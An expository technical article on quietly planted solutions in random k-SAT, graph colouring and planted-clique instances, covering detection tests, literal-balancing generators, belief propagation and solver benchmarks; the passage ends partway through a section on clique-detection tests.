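# Quiet planting: when a hidden solution leaves a random instance looking random

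## Planted and random instances, and what it takes to tell them apart

A planted instance is a random puzzle built around a solution picked in advance. Planting is quiet when it leaves the puzzle's typical properties unchanged, so that the result looks like one drawn at random without a chosen solution. These puzzles are large, with thousands or millions of variables and random constraints. Their theory spans combinatorics, statistical physics and computational complexity, and mostly concerns satisfiability, graph colouring and the clique problem.

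### Three puzzles and their random versions

In k-SAT, each variable is true or false. Each constraint, called a clause, lists k literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. For example, "(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃)" is a 3-SAT formula with three variables and two clauses. Each clause forbids a different one of the eight possible assignments, so six solutions remain.

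Graph colouring gives every vertex of a graph one of q colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A triangle plus an isolated vertex has 18 colourings in three colours, because the triangle can be coloured in six ways and the isolated vertex in three. It has none in two colours. The clique problem asks for s vertices that are all joined to one another. A graph on four vertices with all edges but one contains two cliques of size three and none of size four. Z is the number of solutions, which is 6, 18 and 2 in these examples (taking s = 3 in the last).

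The null distribution generates instances without planting a solution. A k-SAT instance has αn clauses, each drawn independently and uniformly from the 2^k · C(n,k) possible clauses, where n is the number of variables, α is the number of clauses per variable, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k variables. For colouring, the instance is a graph drawn uniformly from all graphs with n vertices and dn/2 edges, where d is the average degree. For cliques, it is a graph in which each pair of vertices is joined by an edge independently with probability 1/2.

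Planting starts from the solution. To plant a k-SAT formula, Berthet (2014), in *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems*, draws an assignment uniformly at random and then draws every clause from the (2^k − 1) · C(n,k) that the assignment satisfies. For colouring, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, give each vertex a random colour and then place edges only between vertices of different colours. To plant a clique, one draws a graph from the null distribution, picks s vertices at random and adds any missing edges between them.

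In such a model, detection means deciding whether an instance is planted, and recovery means finding the planted solution or something correlated with it. For the planted clique, there is a wide gap between the size at which these tasks become possible and the size at which they become practical. Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that the largest clique in a null graph has about 2 log₂ n vertices, so brute force can detect and recover any planted clique noticeably larger than that. No known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds until the planted clique's size s reaches the order of √n. For a million vertices, these two sizes are roughly 40 and, up to a constant factor, 1,000.

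### Why anyone plants

The original motive for planting solutions was to make benchmarks for solvers. Random 3-SAT formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.25 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest on formulas near that density. Those formulas would make good benchmarks, except that they are a mix of satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. Many practical solvers use local search, starting from some assignment and flipping variables until every clause holds. Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues point out in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that such a solver stops only when it finds a solution, and has no efficient way to tell an unsatisfiable formula from one that is satisfiable but hard.

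One remedy is to sort the formulas beforehand with a complete solver, which can also prove that no solution exists. But this limits the benchmark to sizes that complete solvers can handle, as Achlioptas, Jia and Moore point out in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*. Planting takes almost no computation and guarantees a solution at any size.

Mathematicians also use planting to study what a typical colouring of a random graph looks like. The direct approach is to draw a null graph and then pick one of its colourings at random, but nobody knows how to do this efficiently at most densities of interest. According to *Planting Colourings Silently* (Bapst, Coja-Oghlan and Efthymiou, 2014), the best sampling algorithms work only for d below q, while random graphs stay colourable up to about 2q ln q. Planting avoids the sampling problem by producing a graph together with a colouring. Both uses depend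 on the planted instance resembling a null one. If planting leaves a trace, a solver may use it to find the solution, and a theorem about planted colourings may not apply to ordinary ones.

### Planting weights each instance by its number of solutions

The resemblance can be put exactly. Take N instances that are equally likely under the null distribution, and list every pair (I, σ) in which σ is a solution of the instance I. The list has N · E[Z] entries, where E[Z] is the average number of solutions under the null distribution. Now draw one pair uniformly. The instance I occurs in Z(I) of the pairs, so its probability is

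P(I) = Z(I) / (N · E[Z]) = (1/N) · Z(I)/E[Z].

An instance with twice the average number of solutions therefore comes up twice as often under planting as under the null distribution, and an instance with no solutions never comes up under planting. Given I, each of its solutions is equally likely to be the planted one, so nothing in the instance distinguishes the planted solution from the others. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, call these the two golden rules of planting.

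A generator picks σ uniformly and then an instance compatible with σ, rather than drawing from a list of pairs. To show when the two methods are equivalent, *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan, 2008) uses a table with a row for every assignment, a column for every instance, and a 1 wherever the assignment solves the instance. Planting picks a row and then a 1 in that row. If all rows hold equally many 1s, this is the same as picking a 1 uniformly from the whole table, and the identity above holds for the generator too. If the columns also held equally many 1s, every instance would have the same Z and planting would not change the distribution of instances.

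In k-SAT, every assignment satisfies exactly the same number of formulas, because it violates just one of the 2^k ways to place negations on any k variables. Berthet uses this count to prove that a formula's planted probability is Z/E[Z] times its null probability. The same symmetry holds for cliques. Fixing the edges inside any set of s vertices leaves all other pairs free, so each set forms a clique in the same number of graphs.

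In colouring, however, the number of edges an assignment permits depends on the sizes of its colour classes, ranging from zero when every vertex has the same colour to a maximum when the classes are equal. This has little effect in large graphs. The class sizes of a random assignment differ from n/q by about √n, which shifts the number of permitted pairs by order n out of order n². With dn/2 edges to place, the number of compatible graphs then changes by no more than a constant factor for typical assignments, so the weighting by Z is still nearly right.

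All this happens even in graphs with four vertices and three edges, coloured with three colours. There are 20 such graphs. Sixteen are trees, with 3 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 24 colourings each, and four consist of a triangle and a spare vertex, with 18 each. That makes 456 pairs of a graph and a colouring, of which 72 involve a triangle.

| Graph | How many | Colourings of each | Null probability | Uniform pair | Colours first |
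|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 16 | 24 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.908 |
| Triangle and spare vertex | 4 | 18 | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.092 |

Planting lowers the probability of a triangle from 0.200 to 0.158 because graphs with a triangle have fewer colourings. All 20 graphs are colourable, so the drop does not come from discarding unsolvable instances. People easily confuse planting with conditioning on the existence of a solution. *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008), a work on random satisfiability, distinguishes the satisfiable ensemble, which gives every satisfiable formula equal weight, from the planted ensemble, which does not.

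The last column of the table shows what an actual generator would do with four vertices. Of the 81 ways to colour them, 78 allow three edges, but only the 36 that use all three colours allow a triangle. Each of those 36 is compatible with ten three-edge graphs, two of which contain a triangle, so the probability of a triangle is 36/78 · 2/10 = 0.092. Lopsided colourings get as much weight here as balanced ones, even though they are compatible with few graphs. In a graph with a million vertices, badly lopsided colourings hardly ever come up.

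### Tests and their errors

A test is a rule that takes an instance and returns "planted" or "null". It can err by raising a false alarm on a null instance or by missing a planted one. One test returns "planted" whenever the formula has a solution. This test never misses a planted instance, but below the satisfiability threshold nearly every null formula also has a solution, so its false alarm rate is close to 1.

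The best test uses the likelihood ratio, the planted probability of the instance divided by its null probability. By the identity this ratio is Z/E[Z], so the test amounts to counting solutions and returning "planted" when there are more than average. Its two error rates add up to 1 − TV, and no other test has a smaller sum. TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In terms of Z it is

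TV = E[max(0, 1 − Z/E[Z])],

with the average over null instances. For a uniform pair on four vertices E[Z] is 22.8, and the formula gives 0.2 · (1 − 18/22.8) = 0.042. The corresponding test returns "planted" for every tree. It raises a false alarm with probability 0.800 and misses with probability 0.158, a sum of 0.958, where blind guessing gets 1.

How different planted instances look from random ones depends on how far Z, the number of solutions, strays from its average. Suppose that of a thousand equally likely instances, one had a million solutions and the others had one each. Planting would then produce the instance with a million solutions 99.9 per cent of the time. If all thousand had about the same number of solutions, planted instances would be nearly indistinguishable from random ones.

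Berthet finds how many clauses it takes to tell planted k-SAT formulas from random ones. As long as no variable appears in two clauses, each clause multiplies the number of satisfying assignments by exactly 1 − 2^−k, so Z equals its average and the likelihood ratio is 1. Repeated variables begin to appear, as in the birthday problem, when the number of clauses reaches the order of √n. Every test is close to guessing at a small multiple of √n clauses, but at a large multiple Z usually lies far below its average and the likelihood ratio test succeeds. This threshold is far below the number of clauses in the hard formulas, which is several times n.

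### Estimating Z with belief propagation

Counting the solutions of a formula is #P-complete, so the optimal test is impractical to compute. Physicists estimate ln Z on sparse random instances with belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probability estimates between variables and constraints until the estimates stop changing.

For colouring, every edge carries a message in each direction. The message from vertex u to its neighbour v holds, for each colour c, an estimate of the probability that u would have colour c if v were absent. Since u can take colour c only if none of its other neighbours has it, the update rule is

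ψ(u→v, c) ∝ product over neighbours w of u, other than v, of (1 − ψ(w→u, c)),

rescaled so that the q values sum to 1. If q = 3 and another neighbour is certainly red, the value for red drops to zero. On a tree the final messages are exact. Sparse random graphs look like trees around almost every vertex, which is why the method often works there too.

Messages that give every colour probability 1/q always satisfy the rule. Substituting them into the physicists' formula for ln Z gives n ln q + (dn/2) ln(1 − 1/q). This is also ln E[Z] to leading order, because each of the qⁿ colour assignments gives the endpoints of a random edge different colours with probability about 1 − 1/q. The typical Z and the average Z therefore agree on the exponential scale wherever the uniform messages describe the graph correctly. Coja-Oghlan, Krzakala and colleagues (2016) proved in *Information-theoretic thresholds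 from the cavity method* that the two agree for every q ≥ 3 up to the condensation threshold. Above that density, a few clusters of similar colourings contain most of the solutions, and the typical Z is exponentially smaller than the average.

Krzakala and Zdeborová ran message passing twice on the same planted graphs, starting once from random messages and once from messages fully confident in the planted colours. When both runs end at the uniform messages, starting from the planted colouring has no lasting effect. In some graphs, only the run that began in the planted colours stays near them. Messages that start close to the solution then remain there, but an algorithm started without information about the planted colours misses it.

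### Degrees of indistinguishability

"Cannot be told apart" has at least four meanings in this literature:

1. The total variation distance tends to zero, so that no test, however much computation it uses, does better than guessing.
2. The two distributions are contiguous, meaning that every event whose probability vanishes under one also vanishes under the other, so that no test can drive both its errors to zero.
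3. Only exponentially unlikely events transfer: whatever has probability at most e^(−cn) under planting, for some constant c > 0, has vanishing probability under the null distribution.
4. All efficient tests fail, even though a slow one might succeed.

Vanishing total variation implies contiguity, and contiguity implies the transfer of exponentially unlikely events. Each condition is strictly stronger than the next. For example, large planted 3-colourable graphs of fixed average degree contain on average a quarter fewer triangles than null graphs. Counting triangles therefore beats guessing, so the total variation does not vanish. But the counts stay small and fluctuate too much for the test to become reliable, and contiguity can still hold.

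Efficient tests can fail even when the total variation distance is close to 1, so their failure has to be measured separately from that distance. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan credit Juels and Peinado with showing that planting a clique of size (1 + ε) log₂ n barely changes the distribution of the graph. For larger planted cliques, between 2 log₂ n and √n, the distance is close to 1 and brute force can detect the clique, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can. No one has proved that all efficient algorithms fail, and the evidence comes from restricted classes, such as tests that threshold a low-degree polynomial.

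The word "quiet" has been used in several of these senses. Krzakala and Zdeborová introduced it for planted graphs whose properties match those of random graphs, except that the planted solution exists. Bapst and colleagues use it for the transfer of exponentially unlikely events and propose "silent" for contiguity, in the direction from planted to null. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) uses "quiet" for mutual contiguity, meaning that any property that holds with high probability in one ensemble also holds with high probability in the other.

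k-SAT shows how little the transfer of exponentially unlikely events guarantees. With n^(3/4) clauses, almost all variables are free, so ln Z differs from ln E[Z] by much less than n and the transfer holds. Yet Berthet has a polynomial-time test that already detects planting in such formulas with vanishing error. At any constant number of clauses per variable the typical Z lies below its average by an exponential factor, as he also proves, and uniform planting then favours formulas that the null distribution almost never produces.

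## Literal counts that expose planted satisfiability formulas, and ways to balance them

Uniformly planted k-SAT formulas differ from null ones in the signs of their literals. Suppose k = 3 and the planted assignment makes every variable true. Any other case reduces to this one by swapping the false variables with their negations. Of the eight ways to place negations on three variables, the planted assignment rules out only the one with all three negated. The other seven contain 21 literals, 12 of them positive. A literal therefore agrees with the planted value of its variable with probability 12/21 = 4/7, compared with 1/2 in a null formula. For general k the probability is 2^(k−1)/(2^k − 1), which gets closer to 1/2 as clauses get longer. It is 8/15 for k = 4 and 16/31 for k = 5. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, call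 formulas planted this way naive.

### How majority vote finds the solution

Majority vote gives each variable the value that makes most of its occurrences true. At α = 4, a variable occurs 12 times on average, and the occurrences that agree with the planted value outnumber the others by an average of 12/7, about 1.7. The standard deviation of this margin is about 3.5, so the vote is right for roughly 69 per cent of the variables. It is right for 87 per cent at 20 clauses per variable and for 97 per cent at 60. Getting every variable right takes a density proportional to ln n, about 300 clauses per variable when n = 10,000.

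More refined algorithms need far fewer clauses. Krivelevich, Sudakov and Vilenchik report in *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) that an algorithm by Flaxman solves almost every naive 3-SAT formula in polynomial time once α exceeds some constant. Like majority vote, it benefits from additional clauses because they provide more evidence about the same assignment.

Local search exploits the bias without counting literals. WalkSAT, the local search solver in most of the experiments below, starts from a random assignment. It repeatedly picks a violated clause and flips one of its variables, either at random or so as to break as few other clauses as possible. All the literals in a violated clause are false, so the flip makes one of them true. Early in the search, a random flip sets the variable to its planted value with probability 4/7, and the assignment drifts towards the planted one.

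A neural network can learn majority vote through training. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) examines NeuroSAT, a network that solves formulas by repeatedly updating an internal state. The assignment read from that state after the first update matches majority vote on all three kinds of formula in the study, one of which is planted.

### A test that does not need the solution

The bias also makes it possible to detect planting without knowing or looking for the planted assignment. Two occurrences of the same variable share a planted value, so they have equal signs with probability (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49 in a naive formula, compared with 1/2 in a null one. A single occurrence doesn't help, because the variable's planted value is equally likely to be true or false.

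A test can add up this small excess over all pairs. Let Pᵢ and Nᵢ be the numbers of positive and negated occurrences of variable i, and compute

T = sum over i of [(Pᵢ − Nᵢ)² − (Pᵢ + Nᵢ)].

Expanding the square gives one term for every ordered pair of occurrences, and subtracting Pᵢ + Nᵢ removes the terms that pair an occurrence with itself. Each remaining unordered pair contributes +2 if its signs are equal and −2 if they are opposite. There are about n(kα)²/2 such pairs.

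In a null formula, T has mean zero and standard deviation kα√(2n). In a naive formula, each pair adds 2/(2^k − 1)² on average, so T has mean n(kα)²/(2^k − 1)². For 3-SAT with n = 10,000 and α = 4, there are about 720,000 pairs. The naive mean is then about 29,400 and the null standard deviation about 1,700, so the means are about 17 null standard deviations apart. The standard deviation of T is slightly larger in naive formulas, about 2,000, but a cut-off halfway between the means still almost never misclassifies a formula of either kind.

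With m = αn clauses, the separation in standard deviations is

km / ((2^k − 1)² √(2n)),

or about m/(23√n) for k = 3. The test therefore works once the number of clauses greatly exceeds √n. For a million variables, a separation of five deviations takes about 115,000 clauses, roughly one for every nine variables. A formula this sparse is very easy to solve, but its signs still show that someone planted it.

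Berthet's polynomial-time test uses fewer of the same coincidences. It looks only at the first literal of each clause. For every variable that occurs there at least twice, it checks whether the first two occurrences have the same sign. The test returns "planted" if the share of matching pairs exceeds 1/2 + 1/(4(2^k − 1)²), halfway between its null and planted values. This is enough to prove that a large multiple of √n clauses suffices for any fixed error rate. In practice the test ignores most of the evidence, because each variable contributes at most one pair. With 10,000 variables, the planted share is at most about two standard deviations above 1/2, however many clauses there are.

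Planting produces an excess of equal signs because it weights each formula by Z, its number of solutions. When two 3-SAT clauses share one variable, 25/32 of all assignments satisfy both clauses if the variable has the same sign in each, and 24/32 do if the signs are opposite. Formulas with more equal signs therefore tend to have more solutions, so planting produces them more often.

### Three ways to balance the literals

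To remove this signature, a generator must make literals agree with the planted assignment exactly half the time without producing a clause that the assignment violates. It therefore has to draw more clauses in which only one literal agrees with the assignment.

**Setting the clause types.** In 2002 Barthel and colleagues gave each type of 3-SAT clause its own probability. Let p₀ be the probability of the sign pattern with no false literal under the planted assignment, p₁ that of each of the three patterns with one false literal, and p₂ that of each of the three patterns with two. Then p₀ + 3p₁ + 3p₂ = 1. In their physical picture, each variable is a magnetic spin and the energy is the number of violated clauses. The part of the energy that depends on a single variable is its local field, which is proportional to Pᵢ − Nᵢ. Measured towards the planted value, the average field is

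(3α/8)(p₀ + p₁ − p₂).

For naive formulas, with all three probabilities equal to 1/7, this is 3α/56. It is zero when

p₁ = (1 − 4p₀)/6 and p₂ = (1 + 2p₀)/6,

which leaves p₀ free to range from 0 to 1/4.

At the upper end of this range, p₀ = 1/4, the formulas are easy to solve. No clause has exactly one false literal, so the planted assignment makes an odd number of literals true in every clause. One can then replace each clause with a linear equation modulo 2, stating that the exclusive-or (XOR) of its literals is true, and solve the system by Gaussian elimination in time of order n³. For smaller p₀, some clauses have two true literals, and the planted assignment violates their equations. The system then has no solution once there are more than about 0.918 equations per variable, which is far below the densities of interest.

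**Hiding the complement too.** Achlioptas and colleagues instead use a generator that rejects every clause that the planted assignment or its complement violates, so both are solutions. Each remaining sign pattern has a mirror image with true and false literals exchanged, and this symmetry balances the literals for every k. For k = 3, this is the same as setting p₀ = 0.

They compare the two generators by the expected number of solutions that agree with the planted assignment on a fraction x of the variables. For naive formulas this number is f(x)ⁿ, up to factors polynomial in n, where

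f(x) = x^(−x) (1 − x)^(−(1−x)) · (1 − (1 − x^k)/(2^k − 1))^α.

For two planted solutions the last factor becomes

(1 − (1 − x^k − (1 − x)^k)/(2^k − 2))^α.

The first two factors count assignments and peak at x = 1/2, where a random starting assignment also lies. In a naive formula the last factor increases with x, so solutions become more plentiful towards the planted one. For 3-SAT with 10,000 variables and 4.25 clauses per variable, the expected number of solutions at 51 per cent agreement with the planted one is about e^51 times the number at 50 per cent. With two planted solutions the curve is symmetric about x = 1/2, so its slope there is zero.

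**Weighting by satisfied literals.** Jia and colleagues plant one assignment and draw a clause with t > 0 true literals with probability proportional to γ^t. The naive generator corresponds to γ = 1. For k = 3 there are three patterns with one true literal, three with two and one with three. The surplus of true over false literals is thus proportional to

−3γ + 3γ² + 3γ³,

which vanishes when γ + γ² = 1, at γ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. For general k the condition is

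(1 − γ)(1 + γ)^(k−1) = 1.

Jia and colleagues call formulas with a smaller γ "deceptive", because most of their literals disagree with the planted assignment. At γ = 0.3, only 42 per cent agree. Such formulas lead local search and majority heuristics away from the planted solution.

Deceptive formulas can be hard to solve, but they are not quiet. T depends on the square of the bias, so the test works equally well whichever direction the bias takes. At γ = 0.3, with n = 10,000 and α = 4, the mean of T is about 33,700, or nearly 20 null standard deviations, more than for a naive formula. Someone who knew the formula was deceptive could also reverse the majority vote and get about 70 per cent of the planted values right.

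### How solvers fared

The experiments of 2002 to 2005 used three kinds of solver. WalkSAT is a local search solver. zChaff and Satz are complete solvers, which fix variables one at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Survey Propagation passes messages between clauses and variables, much as belief propagation does, and uses the results to fix variables.

| Solver and setting | Naive | Two solutions | γ = 0.618 | Null | Source |
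|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WalkSAT, time at the hardest density | n^1.58 (density 5.1) | n^2.3 (density 4.1) | – | exponential (density 4.25) | Barthel and colleagues |
| WalkSAT, density 5.5, n = 50 to 600 | polynomial | polynomial | exponential | – | Jia and colleagues |
| zChaff, density 20 to 60, n = 1,000 or 3,000 | 2 to 5 orders of magnitude fewer branchings | almost as many branchings as null | – | baseline | Achlioptas and colleagues |
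| Survey Propagation, n = 10,000, highest density solved | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.25 | 4.25 | Jia and colleagues |

Naive formulas are the easiest in every row, and WalkSAT easily solved those with 10,000 variables. Null formulas at densities of 20 and above are almost certainly unsatisfiable, so zChaff has to rule out every assignment. It searched almost as exhaustively on formulas with two planted solutions before finding one.

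Satz was an exception, needing about as many branchings on naive formulas as on the others. Achlioptas and colleagues attribute this to Satz always trying "false" first, whatever the signs in the formula, which puts the planted assignment at a random place in the search tree. Their explanation supports the view that zChaff's advantage comes from the literal counts rather than another property of planted formulas.

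Survey Propagation failed on naive formulas above a density of 5.6, and Achlioptas and colleagues had no explanation for this. The bias of each variable becomes clearer as clauses accumulate, so one would expect the algorithm to solve these formulas at any high density. Doubling the number of variables or allowing five times as many iterations did not change the limit.

The Unit Clause heuristic, a simpler algorithm, allows an exact comparison. It sets random literals to true, except that whenever a clause has only one literal left, it satisfies that literal. It never backtracks. On null 3-SAT formulas it succeeds with constant probability below 8/3 ≈ 2.667 clauses per variable and almost always fails above that ratio. Differential equations give exactly the same limit for formulas with two planted solutions and for those with γ = 0.618. For naive formulas the limit is slightly higher, at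 2.679.

For clause types chosen by p₀, Barthel and colleagues find that difficulty depends on how the planted solution comes to dominate as clauses are added. When p₀ is between about 0.077 and 1/4, the change is abrupt. At about 4.25 clauses per variable, many variables start to take the same value in every solution, from 72 per cent of them at the lower end of the range to 94 per cent at the upper end. WalkSAT's running time grows exponentially there because it gets trapped among assignments that violate few clauses but are unrelated to the planted one. Below 0.077, the change is more gradual and solutions are easy to find. WalkSAT takes exponential time even at p₀ = 1/4, where linear algebra solves the formulas quickly.

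Barthel and colleagues also argue that for p₀ strictly between 0 and 1/4 their generator can produce every satisfiable 3-SAT formula, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of its output unless P = NP. But this is also true of the naive generator, whose formulas are typically easy. The argument applies only to the worst case, and the evidence that typical formulas from their generator are hard comes from the experiments.

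The two sets of experiments disagree slightly near the 0.077 boundary. Weighting with γ = 0.618 gives p₀ ≈ 0.073, just on the easy side, yet Jia and colleagues measured exponential growth there. Their runs stopped at 600 variables, which may be too few to distinguish slow exponential growth from a high power of n.

Deceptive formulas were harder still for WalkSAT, at least above a certain density. At lower densities they also have solutions that disagree with the planted assignment on more than half the variables, and the misleading literals guide solvers to these. Once such solutions disappear, the literals no longer guide solvers to a solution. At γ = 0.5 they disappear by 5.6 clauses per variable at the latest, since their expected number is exponentially small beyond that. With γ = 0.4 and only 200 variables, WalkSAT typically found no solution within 10⁸ flips above a density of about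 5. The formulas became hard for WalkSAT near the densities where zChaff was slowest and where Survey Propagation stopped working.

### What newer solvers do with balanced formulas

Researchers still use Barthel's generator to produce hard formulas. *A Generative Neural Annealer for Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) tests on formulas with zero average field at 4.3 clauses per variable. However, *Acceleration of digital memcomputing by jumps* (2024) cites earlier studies in which digital memcomputing machines, solvers that simulate a dynamical system, scaled polynomially on Barthel's formulas and exponentially on XOR formulas.

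Counting true literals has also improved local search. Schwardt and Budich (2025), in *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints*, studied where WalkSAT gets stuck on these formulas at density 4.27. On the hard ones, the assignments where it gets stuck make many more literals true than the solutions do. Their solver DOCSAT therefore penalises flips that increase the number of true literals, a change it computes directly from Pᵢ − Nᵢ. The chance that a single run succeeds fell by about 0.2 per cent with each added variable for WalkSAT and by about 0.03 per cent for DOCSAT. At 5,000 variables, these rates reduce the chance of success by a factor of roughly e^(−10) for WalkSAT and e^(−1.5) for DOCSAT.

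Balancing stops Pᵢ − Nᵢ from revealing which value a variable has in the planted solution. But it gives a new clue to anyone who knows how the formula was generated, because the planted solution must make half of all literals true, whereas WalkSAT tends to work among assignments that make about 55 per cent true.

Schwardt and Budich (2026), in *Targeting Clause Type Distributions*, take this further with TSAT, a solver that steers towards prescribed numbers of clauses with one, two and three true literals. In the benchmarks TSAT receives the correct numbers, but without them it could try all the possibilities, since there are only about n². Across all mixtures of clause types at five clauses per variable, the hardest formulas for TSAT were those in which the planted solution makes exactly half the literals true, as Barthel and colleagues had predicted.

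A small departure from balance makes the formulas much easier for TSAT. With p₀ = 0.2 and balanced literals, TSAT reached about 1,500 variables and the complete solver CaDiCaL reached about 500. In a nearby mixture, where the planted solution makes 53 per cent of the literals true, TSAT solved every formula up to 10,000 variables. CaDiCaL's performance hardly depended on the mixture.

### Balanced literals, correlated pairs

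Planting two solutions and setting γ = 0.618 balance single literals equally well, but WalkSAT and Survey Propagation do better on formulas with two planted solutions. The two kinds of formula differ in how literals appear together in a clause.

Score a literal +1 if the planted assignment makes it true and −1 if it makes it false. In a clause with three true literals, the product of any two scores is +1. In a clause with one or two true literals, one of the three pairs has product +1 and the other two have −1, so the average is −1/3. Over all clauses the average product is

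p₀ − (1 − p₀)/3 = (4p₀ − 1)/3.

| Generator | Three true | Two true | One true | Literal agrees | Average product of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.571 | −0.143 |
| Two solutions | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.333 |
| γ = 0.618 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.573 | 0.500 | −0.236 |
| XOR | 0.250 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0 |

Both repairs make the correlation between pairs stronger than in naive formulas, and hiding the complement more than doubles it. The correlation disappears only when p₀ = 1/4, which among balanced generators is the XOR case.

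No other choice of 3-SAT clauses can avoid this. Let a be the average score of a literal, counting true as +1 and false as −1, let b be the average product of two scores in a clause, and let c be the average product of all three. The probability that all three literals are false is (1 − 3a + 3b − c)/8, and planting requires it to be zero. If a and b are both zero, c must equal 1. The three scores then always multiply to +1, so every clause has an odd number of true literals, which is the XOR case.

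A solver can use the correlation once it has some of the variables right. With two planted solutions, a literal is true with probability 2/3 if a given neighbour in its clause is false, and with probability 1/3 if that neighbour is true. For γ = 0.618 these probabilities are 0.618 and 0.382, and in the XOR case both are 1/2. Jia and colleagues give a similar explanation for WalkSAT's polynomial running time on two-solution formulas, in which a few variables happen to agree with one of the planted assignments and their neighbours then follow. This fits an experiment by Achlioptas and colleagues, where two-solution formulas became nearly as easy as naive ones when WalkSAT started from assignments that already agreed with one planted solution on 75 per cent of the variables.

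Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, classify generators by their distribution complexity r, the smallest number of literals in a clause whose signs are jointly correlated with the planted assignment. Distribution complexity is 1 for naive formulas, 2 for the balanced ones and 3 for XOR formulas with k = 3. Longer clauses allow values of r up to k − 1 without using XOR. The number of clauses that known efficient algorithms need grows roughly as n^(r/2).

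Balancing raises the number of clauses needed for detection from order √n to order n. A test based on pairs needs clauses that share two variables, and a 3-SAT formula contains only about 9α² such pairs of clauses, however large n is, or 144 at α = 4. The sum of the products of their signs has a standard deviation of 12 under the null and a mean of 16 with two planted solutions. This test beats guessing, but unlike the occurrence test it does not improve as n grows.

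With far fewer than n clauses, no test can detect planting in balanced formulas. Such a formula almost surely contains no closed chain of clauses, so one can remove its clauses one at a time, each sharing at most one variable with those that remain. Because the formula is balanced, the planted value of that shared variable does not affect the probabilities of the clause's signs after averaging over the other two variables. Every arrangement of signs is therefore exactly as likely under planting as under the null distribution. Berthet had suggested balanced generators as candidates for a detection threshold of order n. At constant density closed chains do occur, but physicists have calculated that formulas balanced with γ remain contiguous with null ones up to a certain density.

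## Detecting a planted clique by edge counts, degrees and the top eigenvalue

Planting a clique creates a surplus of edges, much as naive planting in k-SAT creates a surplus of literals that agree with the solution. In a null graph, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2. About half of the pairs among the s chosen vertices are therefore already joined, and planting joins the rest, which adds about s²/4 edges.

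The examples below use n = 10,000. A null graph of this size has about 25 million edges, and its largest clique usually has 21 vertices.

### Cliques too small to detect

Planting weights each graph by Z/E[Z], where Z is now the number of cliques with s vertices, so its effect depends on how much Z varies between null graphs. To find the variance of Z, take two random sets of s vertices that share ℓ vertices, and hence ℓ(ℓ−1)/2 pairs. If the first set is a clique, the shared pairs already have their edges, which makes the second set 2^(ℓ(ℓ−1)/2) times as likely to be a clique too. Therefore

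E[Z²]/E[Z]² = sum over ℓ of P(ℓ) · 2^(ℓ(ℓ−1)/2),

where P(ℓ) is the probability that the two sets share exactly ℓ vertices. The variance of Z/E[Z] is this sum minus 1.

For cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n vertices, the two ends of the sum contribute most of the variance. Sets that share two vertices add about s⁴/(2n²), which is tiny for such small s. Sets that coincide add 1/E[Z], which is small as long as a null graph contains many cliques of size s. Cheng Mao (2025) proves in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* that the variance tends to zero whenever s is at most (2 − ε) log₂ n. The error rates of any test sum to at least 1 minus half the standard deviation of Z/E[Z], and this bound then tends to 1.

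In a graph with 10,000 vertices, a planted clique goes from undetectable to detectable as its size increases from 20 to 22. A null graph contains about 25,700 cliques of size 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3% of that average, so the false-alarm and miss rates of any test for a planted 20-clique add up to at least 0.98. The average number of cliques of size 22 is only 0.0025, so a test that looks for one never misses a planted clique and gives a false alarm on at most one null graph in 400.

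Juels and Peinado wanted to use such cliques in cryptography. A greedy search repeatedly adds a random vertex joined to all those chosen so far. In a null graph, it finds cliques of about log₂ n vertices, half the size of the largest. Karp conjectured in 1976 that no polynomial-time algorithm finds cliques of size (1 + ε) log₂ n. If he was right, and if planting does not make the search easier, someone who plants a clique of 1.5 log₂ n vertices knows a solution that others cannot find in polynomial time.

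Juels and Peinado proved that if an algorithm finds cliques of size (1 + ε) log₂ n in planted graphs with probability at least one over a polynomial, it does so in null graphs too. *Cryptographic Applications of Graph Theoretic Constructions* (Stebila, 2004) extends the theorem from edge probability 1/2 to any constant edge probability, using only a crude bound on the variance of Z. The proof shows that planting rarely produces graphs in which Z is more than a certain power of n times its average. For every other graph, planting raises the graph's probability by at most that factor. An algorithm that succeeds on planted graphs with probability n^(−j) therefore succeeds on null graphs with probability of order n^(−3j−10) or more.

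The scheme has practical weaknesses. A brute-force search through all sets of 2 log₂ n vertices takes time 2^(O(log² n)). In *On Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives*, Alston and Wo (2017) consider this potentially feasible for an attacker. Stebila finds that an attacker has a real chance of success on graphs with 1,000 vertices, and that graphs large enough to be safe are too big to exchange. A graph with 10,000 vertices already takes about 6 megabytes.

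### Three tests on 10,000 vertices

**Edge count.** The number of edges in a null graph has a standard deviation of n/(2√2), about 3,500. Planting therefore shifts it by

s²/(√2 n)

standard deviations, which is 0.7 for s = 100, 2.8 for s = 200 and 6.4 for s = 300. With a cut-off halfway between the two means, the test misclassifies about 36 per cent, 8 per cent and 0.07 per cent of graphs of either kind.

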